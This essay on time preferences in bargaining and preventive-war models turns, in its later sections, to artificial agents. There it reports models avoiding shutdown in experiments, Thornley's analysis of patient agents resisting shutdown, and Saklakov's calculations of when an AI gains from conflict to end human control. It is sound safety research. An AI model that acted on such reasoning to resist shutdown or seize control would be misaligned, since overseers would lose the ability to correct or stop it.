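A patient party can win terms that its partner will not keep. Suppose one fleet has a discount rate of 1% and the other 30%. Rubinstein's formula for rapid offers would give the impatient fleet about 3% of the benefits. Under the enforcement condition above, that fleet will cheat if it gets less than 31%. If the patient fleet wants the deal to last, it has to offer about ten times the share given by Rubinstein's formula.

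Agreement is immediate in Rubinstein's model because neither player has anything to learn by waiting. If each side is unsure how much the other loses from delay, a side that loses little may have to hold out to prove it. Fearon analyses a version of his own model in which each state knows only its own loss from having no deal. States that lose less hold out longer, and the expected delay again grows in proportion to 1/ρ. When the parties can propose any split, models with private information give conflicting results. In some, agreement becomes almost immediate as the loss from delay shrinks, while in others the wait grows without limit.

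### When power is about to shift

Some parties can fight for a resource instead of bargaining over it. Fearon showed in 1995 how an expected change in military strength could lead to preventive war, in which a declining state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning. In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley derives the exact condition for such a war and examines how it depends on the discount factor.

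Two states, A and B, share a resource that yields 1 every period. In each period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. War imposes a one-time loss of c on each side, and the winner keeps the whole resource from then on. A would win a war now with probability p₁, and a war started in any later period with a higher probability, p₂.

If B fights now, it can expect (1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c. If it waits, the most A can give it this period is the entire resource, worth 1. From the next period A will offer only what B could then get by fighting, which is (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c. B therefore attacks, even if A offers it everything today, when

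(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[(1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c]

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives the condition for preventive war:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

As δ rises, the left side grows because B gives more weight to its future weakness. The right side shrinks because a one-time loss of c matters less relative to benefits that last many periods. Tingley uses p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2.

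| Discount factor δ | δp₂ − p₁ | c(1 − δ)² | B's value from war now | B's highest possible value from peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.098 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.19 | 0.018 | 2.13 | 1.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.002 | 6.80 | 3.52 |

With these values, B prefers war whenever δ is above 0.5. Both sides could do better than war, however. At δ = 0.7, getting 64% of the resource in every period would be worth as much to B as fighting. A would then keep 36%, worth 1.2 in total, compared with 0.8 from war. But from the second period onwards, B would be too weak to demand more than 24%, so A could take 76%. B knows this and does not believe A's promise to keep giving it 64%.

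This is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. Repeated dealings don't solve it here because B can punish A only by going to war, and by the time A broke its promise, B would probably lose.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* generalizes this logic. Peace fails if one side's power grows by more in a single period than the surplus from avoiding a fight. Powell shows that this condition also explains two other kinds of conflict. A large first-strike advantage can cause war because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike. Territory such as the Golan Heights can cause war because whoever holds it becomes stronger in the next dispute, so one concession may lead to others.

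The effect of patience depends heavily on what war destroys. If war causes only a one-off loss, a nearly fully patient B will attack over any increase in A's power, however small. If war instead permanently destroys 20% of the resource, with p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.7, B will attack only if its discount factor is above 0.79. With the same p₁ and p₂, if war permanently destroyed more than about 29%, B would not attack at any discount factor. Patience makes a state give more weight to lasting damage as well as to future shifts in power, so patience alone doesn't favour war.

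B may also be wrong about the future. Otto von Bismarck, whom Tingley quotes, eventually concluded that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". Suppose there is only some chance that A's probability of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7 next period, and that otherwise it will stay at 0.3 forever. If war causes a one-off loss of 0.2, B should attack if it puts that chance above 39% at δ = 0.7, above 9% at δ = 0.9 and above 1% at δ = 0.99. A very patient state could therefore start a war over a threat that probably would never have appeared. If war instead permanently destroyed 20% of the resource, even a fully patient B should attack only if it put the chance above about 63%.

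Long civil wars are some evidence that commitment problems matter in practice. Powell reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Both sides can misjudge each other's strength at first, but after years of fighting they usually know it well. Their failure to settle therefore needs another explanation, which may be that neither side trusts the other to keep a settlement. These figures do not show how patient the fighters were, and researchers have found patience very difficult to measure.

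### Testing preventive war in a laboratory

Tingley tested the prediction by assigning 36 students to games with a 0.3 chance of continuing and another 36 to games with a 0.7 chance. One student in each pair proposed how to divide the resource, and the other could accept or choose a lottery in which player A's chance of winning rose from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 afterwards. Each student played one game with every other student in the session, then repeated the cycle.

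According to the theory, at δ = 0.3, A should first offer B 73% of the resource, so B should accept. At δ = 0.7, B should reject every offer.

| First offers rejected | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first cycle | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second cycle | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70%, second cycle | 35% | 61% |

The treatments barely differed in the first cycle. In the second, students rejected more offers when the game was likely to continue, but the difference across all offers was only weakly significant (one-sided p = 0.08). The theory predicted no rejections at δ = 0.3, but students rejected about half of the offers there.

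Low offers explain some of those rejections. At δ = 0.3, the average first offer was 56% in the first cycle and 63% in the second, so B often had good reason to refuse. The difference between the treatments was clearer among offers of at least 70% (p < 0.01). Students playing A also offered more when δ was 0.7, as if they expected B to be harder to satisfy, which narrowed the overall difference in rejections.

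The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of the effect but not its size. Like the earlier experiments on cooperation, it varied the chance of another period rather than the players' own patience.

### Fighting to end the cost of armed peace

War can also appeal to a patient state whose rival is not growing stronger, if deterring that rival indefinitely costs enough. Powell quotes a message President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953. Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Americans would then have to ask whether "our duty to future generations did not require us to initiate war". The United States never launched such a war.

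*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) models this reasoning. Two equally strong rivals compete for a prize worth Y every period. They can divide it peacefully, but because neither can enforce a promise to disarm, each must keep spending e on arms. If they fight, part of the first period's prize is lost. The winner then keeps the whole prize forever and no longer needs arms, while the loser gets nothing.

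Let D be the value that fighting destroys in the first period. If the rivals settle, each receives Y/2 − e every period. If they fight, each can expect (Y − D)/2 − e in the first period and Y/2 in every later one. Fighting therefore costs each side D/2 now and saves it e in every later period, so it pays when

δe/(1 − δ) > D/2

With a prize of 100, arms costing each side 10 and destruction of 20%, D/2 is 10 and the threshold is δ = 0.5.

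| Discount factor δ | Each side's value from armed peace | Each side's expected value from fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 57 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 400 | 480 |
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 4,980 |

McBride and Skaperdas's own formula allows the rivals to spend different amounts on arms. The threshold is the value destroyed divided by the sum of that value and both sides' arms spending. Here that is 20/(20 + 10 + 10), also 0.5.

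An agreement to disarm would be better than either option. At δ = 0.9, each side would receive 500 if neither ever had to buy arms. But an unarmed state could not defend itself if the other rearmed, and threatening to retaliate later would not deter an attack, because a defeated state cannot retaliate. More patience therefore makes fighting more appealing without making disarmament easier to enforce.

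Patience may also make armed peace more expensive. In an extension of the model where the rivals choose how much to spend on arms, they spend more as δ rises, because victory would give them control of a future they value more. If fighting destroys half of one period's prize, increasing δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles their spending.

The argument for fighting assumes that an even chance of the whole prize is as good as half of it for certain. An agent that dislikes risk may prefer the certain half. Suppose its well-being in each period is the square root of what it receives. In the example, 40 in armed peace gives it about 6.3 units of well-being per period, while an even chance of 100 or nothing gives it only 5 on average. Fighting would then be worse in later periods as well as the first, so the agent would choose armed peace however patient it was.

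Permanent damage can have the same effect. If fighting reduced the prize to 80 in every period, each side could expect 40 in each later period, no more than it gets in armed peace. It would also lose 10 in the first period, so fighting would always leave it worse off.

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model on 72 students. The prize was 100 points a round, arms cost each player 30 points, and fighting destroyed 30 points, which put the threshold at one third. At the start of each match, both students in a pair chose whether to split the prize or fight, and either one could start a conflict alone.

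| Chance of another round | Expected points from settling | Expected points from fighting | Students choosing to fight | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

Students chose to fight much more often when the match was likely to continue. Raising the chance of continuing from 0.5 to 0.75 made little further difference, although the expected gain from fighting rose from 15 points to 75. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that dislike of risk may have held some students back. Others may have misunderstood the game, since more than a quarter chose to fight when there would be no later rounds in which to benefit.

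The results are stronger than Tingley's, but the students faced a simpler choice. The experimenters fixed the cost of arms, eliminated every loser and made a peaceful split last for the rest of the match. The students therefore could not find ways to make disarmament work, and those who were defeated could not take revenge.

### Conditions that restore peace

In *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes* (2015), Garfinkel and Syropoulos model two groups within a country that dispute a valuable resource. The more the future matters to the groups, the more likely it is that conflict is the only equilibrium. Garfinkel and Syropoulos acknowledge that their assumption of permanent victory is important. If losers could start another conflict, the winner would have to keep paying for arms, which could remove the reason for fighting.

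In the example with a prize of 100, suppose the defeated side recovers after n periods and armed peace then resumes. By fighting, each side loses 10 at the start and saves 10 in each of those n periods. Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if δ + δ² + … + δⁿ is greater than 1. If the loser recovers after one period, fighting is never worthwhile. If recovery takes two periods, fighting is worthwhile only when δ is above 0.62. Allies or dispersed forces that survive a defeat can therefore protect peace. They also make it possible to punish a state that breaks a disarmament agreement.

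Enforceable limits on arms reduce what each side spends to keep the peace. If inspectors could hold each side's spending to 2 instead of 10, the threshold value of δ for conflict would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. For very patient rivals, with δ = 0.99, each side's spending would have to be about 0.1 or less to prevent conflict.

The inspections must also be cheap. In the example, disarmament is worth only 20 more to each side than fighting, whatever the discount factor. At δ = 0.99, each side would therefore rather fight than pay more than 0.2 a period for permanent inspections. McBride and Skaperdas expect rivals that value the future highly to have more reason to build courts and other institutions that can enforce agreements. In their model, patience does increase the gain from disarmament over armed peace, but in the example it does not increase the gain over fighting.

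A credible transfer can prevent a preventive war. With Tingley's values and δ = 0.7, B expects 2.13 from attacking and at most 1.56 from peace, a shortfall of 0.57. If A could borrow that amount and pay B at once, B would have no reason to attack. A would keep 1.2 after repaying the loan, compared with 0.8 from war. But a lender would have to trust A to repay the loan after becoming powerful.

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, no transfer would prevent conflict when δ is above the threshold. Armed peace then leaves the two sides with less in total than they expect from fighting, so moving money between them cannot make both prefer peace.

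A rising state could also limit its own power. At δ = 0.7, B would accept peace if A's later chance of winning were capped at 45% instead of 70%. A would again expect 1.2, so it would benefit from the cap as long as it could not remove the cap later. Tingley cites Thomas Chadefaux's (2009) theoretical finding that bargaining over the distribution of power can solve the commitment problem.

Slower shifts in power help because A can compensate B gradually, but the shift must be slower still if B, the declining state, is more patient. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 0.3 to 0.7 in four steps of 0.1. At δ = 0.7, A can keep the peace by offering B 87% of the resource in the first period, then 77%, 67%, 57% and finally 24% forever. At δ = 0.9, B would attack at the start because even the first step is too large. B would hold off only if A's chance of winning rose by no more than about 3.5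 percentage points in the first period.

Peace without arms is sometimes possible even when neither side can rely on future cooperation. In *Self-Enforcing Peace Agreements that Preserve the Status Quo*, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2021) model two parties that can arm and fight over part of their combined output. The model has only one period, so patience plays no role. They find that in some cases the parties can agree to remain unarmed, and neither can gain by breaking the agreement, alone or together with the other. Whether such an agreement exists depends on how destructive war would be, how much of the output is secure and the initial distribution of resources between the parties.

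In a later model of war between states, Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2022) add time preferences and trade. They find that larger gains from trade can reduce spending on arms and make peace easier to sustain, though this too depends on the states' initial resources. When the gains from trade are small, peace can last only if one state starts with considerably more resources than the other.

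## What this implies for artificial agents

The models of conflict above take each side's discount factor as given. The designers of an artificial agent may have some control over its discount factor, so they could try to make it patient or impatient. They first need to know which property they are changing, because people use "long horizon" to refer to at least three different properties.

### Three meanings of a long horizon

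- Task length: METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a system completes half the time.
- Training discount: engineers use a discount factor, γ, to add up rewards while they train a system.
- Concern for distant outcomes: the trained system may itself give more or less weight to what happens far in the future.

A system that can complete long tasks may not care about anything that happens after it hands in the work. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, so the system may finish a week-long task in an hour. Long tasks do require some patience if the reward comes only at the end, but that patience need only last as long as the task. With γ = 0.9 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of about 10⁻⁴⁶, so even a tiny penalty at the first step would outweigh it.

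A high training discount factor doesn't make a system good at long tasks either. A system can give full weight to a result a thousand steps away and still be unable to achieve it. The same γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of less than two minutes if each step takes a second, but more than three months if each takes a day.

The discount factor γ also does not determine what the trained system will care about. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) distinguishes the reward used in training from the resulting agent's preferences. Suppose engineers train a system on day-long tasks without discounting. A system that cares only about the current task could earn the same reward as one that cares about the next century, as long as the second system sees no way for its behaviour in training to affect anything later. The engineers could not tell from the training results which system they had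 built.

### How patience affects shutdown

Thornley studies the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that patience makes such an agent harder to design.

In Thornley's example, an agent's goal is to discover facts. It can discover 50 facts now and then be shut down, or it can spend this period's resources on preventing the shutdown and discover 101 facts in the next period. Thornley argues that to be even minimally useful, an agent has to be patient enough to prefer 101 facts next period to 50 now. Suppose it also doesn't care whether it is shut down after the first period or runs for another period without discovering anything. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid being shut down.

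If the agent discounts by δ per period, it will give up at most 101δ facts. That is 50 facts at δ = 0.5, 90 at δ = 0.9 and 99 at δ = 0.99.

The general theorem applies to any agent whose preferences are transitive and complete and meet two further conditions. (Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.) Such an agent may make sacrifices to keep running, or to have someone press the shutdown button if it expects the next period to go badly for its goals. The more patient it is, the more it will sacrifice in either case.

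An agent would interfere with the shutdown button only if doing so required a smaller sacrifice than it was willing to make. Thornley therefore thinks training impatient agents is promising, but he warns that the more patient an agent is, the more useful it is and the harder it is to shut down safely. It is still an open question whether people can make interference require a greater sacrifice than a useful agent would accept.

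### Whether a request to shut down changes the agent's choice

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that such theorems show it would be hard to shut down an agent about to cause a catastrophe. He replies mainly to another of Thornley's results, that an agent which prefers to keep running will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. Thorstad points out that the result concerns what the agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to.

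A request to stop running could change an artificial agent's choice because it is evidence that continuing may do serious harm. An agent that cares about human wishes may also prefer to comply, even if it would have kept running had nobody asked.

The theorem about patience still holds after Thorstad's reply, but the reply affects what patience would lead an agent to do. If an agent concludes from a shutdown request that continuing would cause lasting harm, then the more patient it is, the more it will give up to make sure the shutdown happens. Patience is dangerous in an agent that still wants to continue after the request.

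Thorstad thinks that anyone who expects agents to ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe needs a separate argument, because sometimes failing to do what people want is much less extreme than ignoring such a warning. Thornley worries that nobody can yet tell whether training has made an agent averse to interfering with the shutdown button in general, or only to the methods its trainers penalised. A patient agent would put more resources into finding a method they had missed. Thorstad's argument is also weaker for routine shutdowns, such as replacing a system with a newer one, because the request then doesn't indicate that anything is wrong.

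Thorstad also examines a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár (2023) that depends directly on γ. Training leaves open how an agent values situations it has never met, and the theorem assumes that the agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. Suppose one of these functions makes shutdown the best choice in a new situation. If the reward for shutdown is swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, shutdown is no longer the best choice when γ is close enough to 1. If there are many such states, most of the agents that training could produce would avoid shutdown.

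Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, because trained systems apply what they have learned to new cases. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

Existing experiments on shutdown provide little evidence about patience. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Thorstad describes, thirteen language models solved a series of maths problems and then learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown and went on to answer later problems in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. The models may simply have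 been following their instructions to finish the problems. A system could behave this way without giving any weight to what happens after the next few problems.

### Agents that are neutral about how long they run

Designers might be able to keep an agent patient without giving it a reason to prolong its own operation. Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. If such an agent will run for two periods either way, it prefers 101 facts in the second period to 50 in the first. But it has no preference between running for one period and running for two, so its patience gives it no reason to prevent a shutdown. Because its preferences are incomplete, Thornley's theorem does not apply to it.

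Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes agents give up a lot of reward. In one game, an agent collects coins for two steps, or for five if it first presses a button that extends the game. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both available coins. A neutral agent presses it only about half the time, and would press it no more often if the longer game offered a thousand coins.

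The number of coins lost can therefore grow without limit, but an agent that chooses the longer game half the time still expects at least half as many coins as an ordinary agent. An agent that randomised over more lengths could lose a much larger share, up to 90% with ten equally likely lengths. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments do not establish how likely this is.

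### Comparing lasting cooperation with conflict

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, an unreviewed paper, asks when a self-interested artificial agent would gain by ending human control over it. The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step while it runs. If it cooperates, there is a chance p at each step that humans will shut it down permanently. If it chooses conflict, it gives up the reward for that step and pays a one-off cost C. It then always wins, and nobody can ever shut it down. The two choices are worth

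cooperation: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

conflict: γ/(1 − γ) − C

The value of cooperation is the survival-adjusted value from earlier, with shutdown as the hazard. The next table applies these formulas to several cases. In the last column, the agent can lose a conflict. This column gives the chance of success above which conflict would bring more expected reward than cooperation, assuming that conflict itself does not reduce the agent's reward and that failure leaves the agent with no further reward.

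| γ | Shutdown chance per step | Value of cooperation | Value of conflict before costs | Break-even cost | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.2 | 9 | Never pays | Never pays |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 99 | 49 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 99 | 8 | 92% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 91.0 | 999 | 908 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 499 | 50% |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown, an agent benefits from conflict if its losses from the conflict are less than about 49 steps' reward. At γ = 0.9 it never benefits, because it values the extra safety less than the reward it gives up in the first step.

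Saklakov's formula for the lowest discount factor γ at which costless conflict benefits an agent simplifies to 1/(1 + √p), where p is the chance of shutdown. This threshold is about 0.91 when p is 1%, 0.97 when it is 0.1% and 0.99 when it is 0.01%. Saklakov claims that almost any agent whose reward does not penalise harm to humans would have a positive incentive for conflict. This contradicts his formula, under which agents with γ below the threshold have no such incentive.

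The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% shutdown chance, conflict is the worse choice even if it has no cost when its chance of success is below about 51%, or when cooperation doubles the agent's reward. Cutting the shutdown chance to 0.1% lowers the break-even cost from 49 to 8.

The agent also gains less from conflict if it faces other dangers, such as hardware failure, that winning would not remove. If these add a separate 1% hazard per step whichever choice it makes, the break-even loss from conflict falls from 49 to about 16.

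Shutdown may also be temporary. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes how Anthropic withdrew two of its models on 12 June 2026 after an American government order, then restored access in stages by 1 July. If each shutdown in Saklakov's model lasted only ten steps, the break-even cost would fall to about 8. An agent that cares about results in the world, such as a medical system that wants patients to recover, may lose even less, because another system could continue its work.

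Assuming a fixed chance of shutdown is a further simplification. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of harm involving AI, coded by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of them. Sometimes the legal authority to stop it was missing, and sometimes the technical capacity was. These figures don't measure the chance of shutdown per step, but they suggest that it depends heavily on institutions and the kind of system.

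The agent's choice between peace and conflict also depends on what humans expect it to do. Saklakov argues that if an agent would gain from conflict and humans know it, they will try to shut it down first, so peace is possible only if the agent expects fighting to leave it worse off. But if humans become more likely to shut the agent down, p rises, and conflict becomes more attractive to the agent. A credible promise to use shutdown rarely would reduce that incentive, but it would also leave people less able to correct a harmful system.

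### Short horizons or secured trade

In Saklakov's model, making the agent care less about the distant future is one way to prevent conflict. The forum post *Can time preferences make AI safe?*, whose author claims no expertise, proposes a question-answering system that places no value on anything after a set time. Deceiving people to gain power usually takes time to plan, and the benefits take longer to arrive. If they would come only after the cut-off, the system has no reason to pursue them, and it might even reveal the plan if doing so earned a reward sooner.

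This depends on training producing the intended cut-off. An agent might also find a harmful plan that succeeds before the cut-off. An agent that gives no weight to next month also has no reason to avoid damage that occurs then, so it may give an answer that pleases its users today but hurts them later.

Gradual discounting avoids a sharp cut-off but still limits what the agent can do. With a 1% chance of shutdown, an agent would need a discount factor of γ = 0.91 or less to guarantee that it has no incentive for costless conflict. It would then give a result 50 steps away less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Saklakov notes that a short-sighted agent may be easier to manage but ineffective at long-term tasks.

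Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose a nearly opposite approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that humans and capable AI systems with conflicting goals would by default face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to attack first. They would give AI systems legal rights to make contracts and hold property, so that both sides could gain from repeated trade. An agent that attacked would lose the benefits of all later trade.

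Saklakov's model gives a rough idea of how large those benefits would have to be. Suppose conflict is certain to succeed, costs nothing and brings the agent the same reward per step as before. Trade must then raise the reward from cooperation by at least the following factors to remove the incentive for conflict:

| γ | Shutdown chance of 1% | Shutdown chance of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.97 | 1.09 |
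| 0.999 | 11 | 2.0 |

If legal rights made trade possible and shutdown rarer, a modest gain could be enough for an agent with γ = 0.99. A more patient agent would need a much larger gain, because it gives more weight to the years after a possible shutdown.

The two proposals also conflict. Secured trade relies on the agent caring about future dealings, so an agent whose patience is below the cooperation threshold will cheat. A known cut-off is worse, because cooperation may unravel backwards from the last deal, as it does between fishing fleets that know their final season. Courts can help by imposing penalties before the agent's horizon ends, but only if they detect the breach quickly.

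Courts must also stay stronger than the parties they judge. If an AI system's power is growing, people may doubt that it will still respect their property once it can safely ignore a court. This is the commitment problem that can lead to preventive war, and a contract signed today does not solve it. Patience could make the shift in power larger, since patient agents tend to save more and win better terms. Secured trade is therefore most promising where neither side expects to escape the law and where trade can serve the AI system's goals.

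### The time preferences of language models

Designers who want to choose an agent's patience have to be able to measure it. Several studies give language models the same questions that psychologists use to measure patience in people.

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave twelve models a list of eight choices between a few cents soon and a few cents in four weeks. Each model reported where in the list it would switch to the later payment, and from this the researchers calculated a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95. They repeated the questions after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

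Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both designed for reasoning, clearly changed their answers in the right direction. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 gave the same answer every time, while the smaller Llama model's answers to the same question varied widely. The two responsive models' answers also depended on the role the prompt gave them: they chose later payments when playing a finance minister and earlier ones when playing a person in a disaster.

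The problem remains with larger sums and longer delays. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, reports that language models have hyperbolic discount rates three to eight times lower than people's. A reward loses half its value in 77 days at the human rate of about 0.013 a day, and in more than 200 days at the models' rates, which were below 0.005. But asking the models to reason step by step made a small model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient.

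Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether 30 models could apply a deadline. Each model chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the first option would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the option that missed the deadline about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, swapping the order had not changed its preference. A model can therefore express a stable preference about time and still be unable to use it in a plan. Several leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

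In a third set of tests, *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) varied both the delay and the extra money offered for waiting. An agent with ordinary time preferences should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger or the delay is shorter. Most of the models, including several designed for reasoning, did not show this pattern consistently, so a single discount rate would describe their choices poorly.

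### Repeated games between language models

Repeated games test the behaviour that matters for cooperation without asking about money or dates. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance of a match ending after each round was 10%, then 25%, then 75%.

Google's Gemini models became less cooperative as the game became more likely to end. After the other player had exploited them, they returned to cooperation 3.4% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, and 1.7% when it was 25%. After they had exploited the other player, the rate fell from 20.2% to 12.8%. At 75%, they always defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving in both situations when the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%.

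The Gemini results fit the theory, but the experiments, like those on people, varied the chance of another round rather than the players' own patience. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* has the same limitation, because its models were responding to a discount factor in their instructions.

High cooperation by itself is even weaker evidence of patience. In the games in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models could exchange messages and played with the same payoffs as the fishing fleets. They cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through all 15 rounds. The instructions gave the current round number but did not indicate when the game would end. A patient player who expected many more rounds might have cooperated, but so might a model that had learned in training that cooperation is the polite response.

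Dal Bó's comparison of random and fixed endings could distinguish between some of these explanations. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) adapts the comparison to language models, with the same continuation probabilities and game lengths. But even if a model cooperates more when the ending is random, it may only be reproducing training text about repeated games.

### Whether stated choices reveal lasting preferences

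So far, language models' stated choices are poor evidence of lasting preferences. The models in these tests neither receive the money nor wait four weeks for it, so their answers don't affect anything they might want. Even when the question is hypothetical, a person answering it has a life in which money and delay matter.

The preferences are also easy to change. Rios-Sialer and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity, without retraining it, and multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4. This suggests that the model contains a representation of time that affects its answers, but it does not show that the model would pursue the same long-term aim across tasks.

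A more informative test would let a system give up something that affects its current task in return for an effect after the task ends. Researchers would repeat the choice with different wording, in different roles and on different days, since Halevy found that even people's answers from a single day are an unreliable guide to their preferences. A system that kept making the same sacrifice would show some concern for later outcomes.
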